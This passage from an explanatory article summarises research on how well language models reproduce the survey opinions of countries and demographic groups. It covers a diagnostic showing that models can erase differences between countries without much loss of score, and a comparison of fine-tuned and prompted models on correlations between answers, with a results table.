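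Chae and colleagues altered the human data directly to see why ordinary scores miss this. Moving every country 20% of the way toward the average left only 62% of the real divergence between countries. That is close to 0.8², or 0.64, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference when differences are small. Yet this change produced an error of just 0.5% of a language model's typical error on the World Values Survey. Giving every country the same distribution produced an error of only 9% of the typical model's, and on a personality test the figure was 2%. The models' errors were so much larger than the differences between countries that a model could erase those differences and barely worsen its score.

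The diagnostic measures only the size of the differences, so a model that swapped Kenya's and India's answers would still score 100%. Chae and colleagues suggest adding a distance that accounts for the order of the answers, or checking whether the model ranks the countries as people do. The human figure also has to be recomputed whenever the countries, questions or answer scales change.

Williams and colleagues look instead at how answers to different questions correlate. If groups that value family highly also tend to respect authority, a representative model should reproduce that link. They compare two ways of making a small model represent ten demographic groups: fine-tuning it on Reddit posts by members of each group, and prompting it to answer as a member.

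Question by question, the fine-tuned models were closer to people for eight of the ten groups. To test the links, Williams and colleagues calculated how strongly each pair of questions correlates across the groups, and then how well the models' correlations matched those in the survey:

| | Match in pattern (1 is perfect) | Typical error in size (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models | 0.09 | **0.64** |
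| Prompted model | **0.16** | 0.68 |
| Shuffled survey answers | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| One half of respondents against the other | 0.999 | 0.006 |

The prompted model was better at predicting which questions go together, and the fine-tuned models were slightly better at predicting how strongly. Both kinds of model gave answers much closer to the shuffled answers than to real people's. Prompting made the answers within a group too uniform, often close to a single stereotyped answer, while fine-tuning often produced more disagreement than the survey found.
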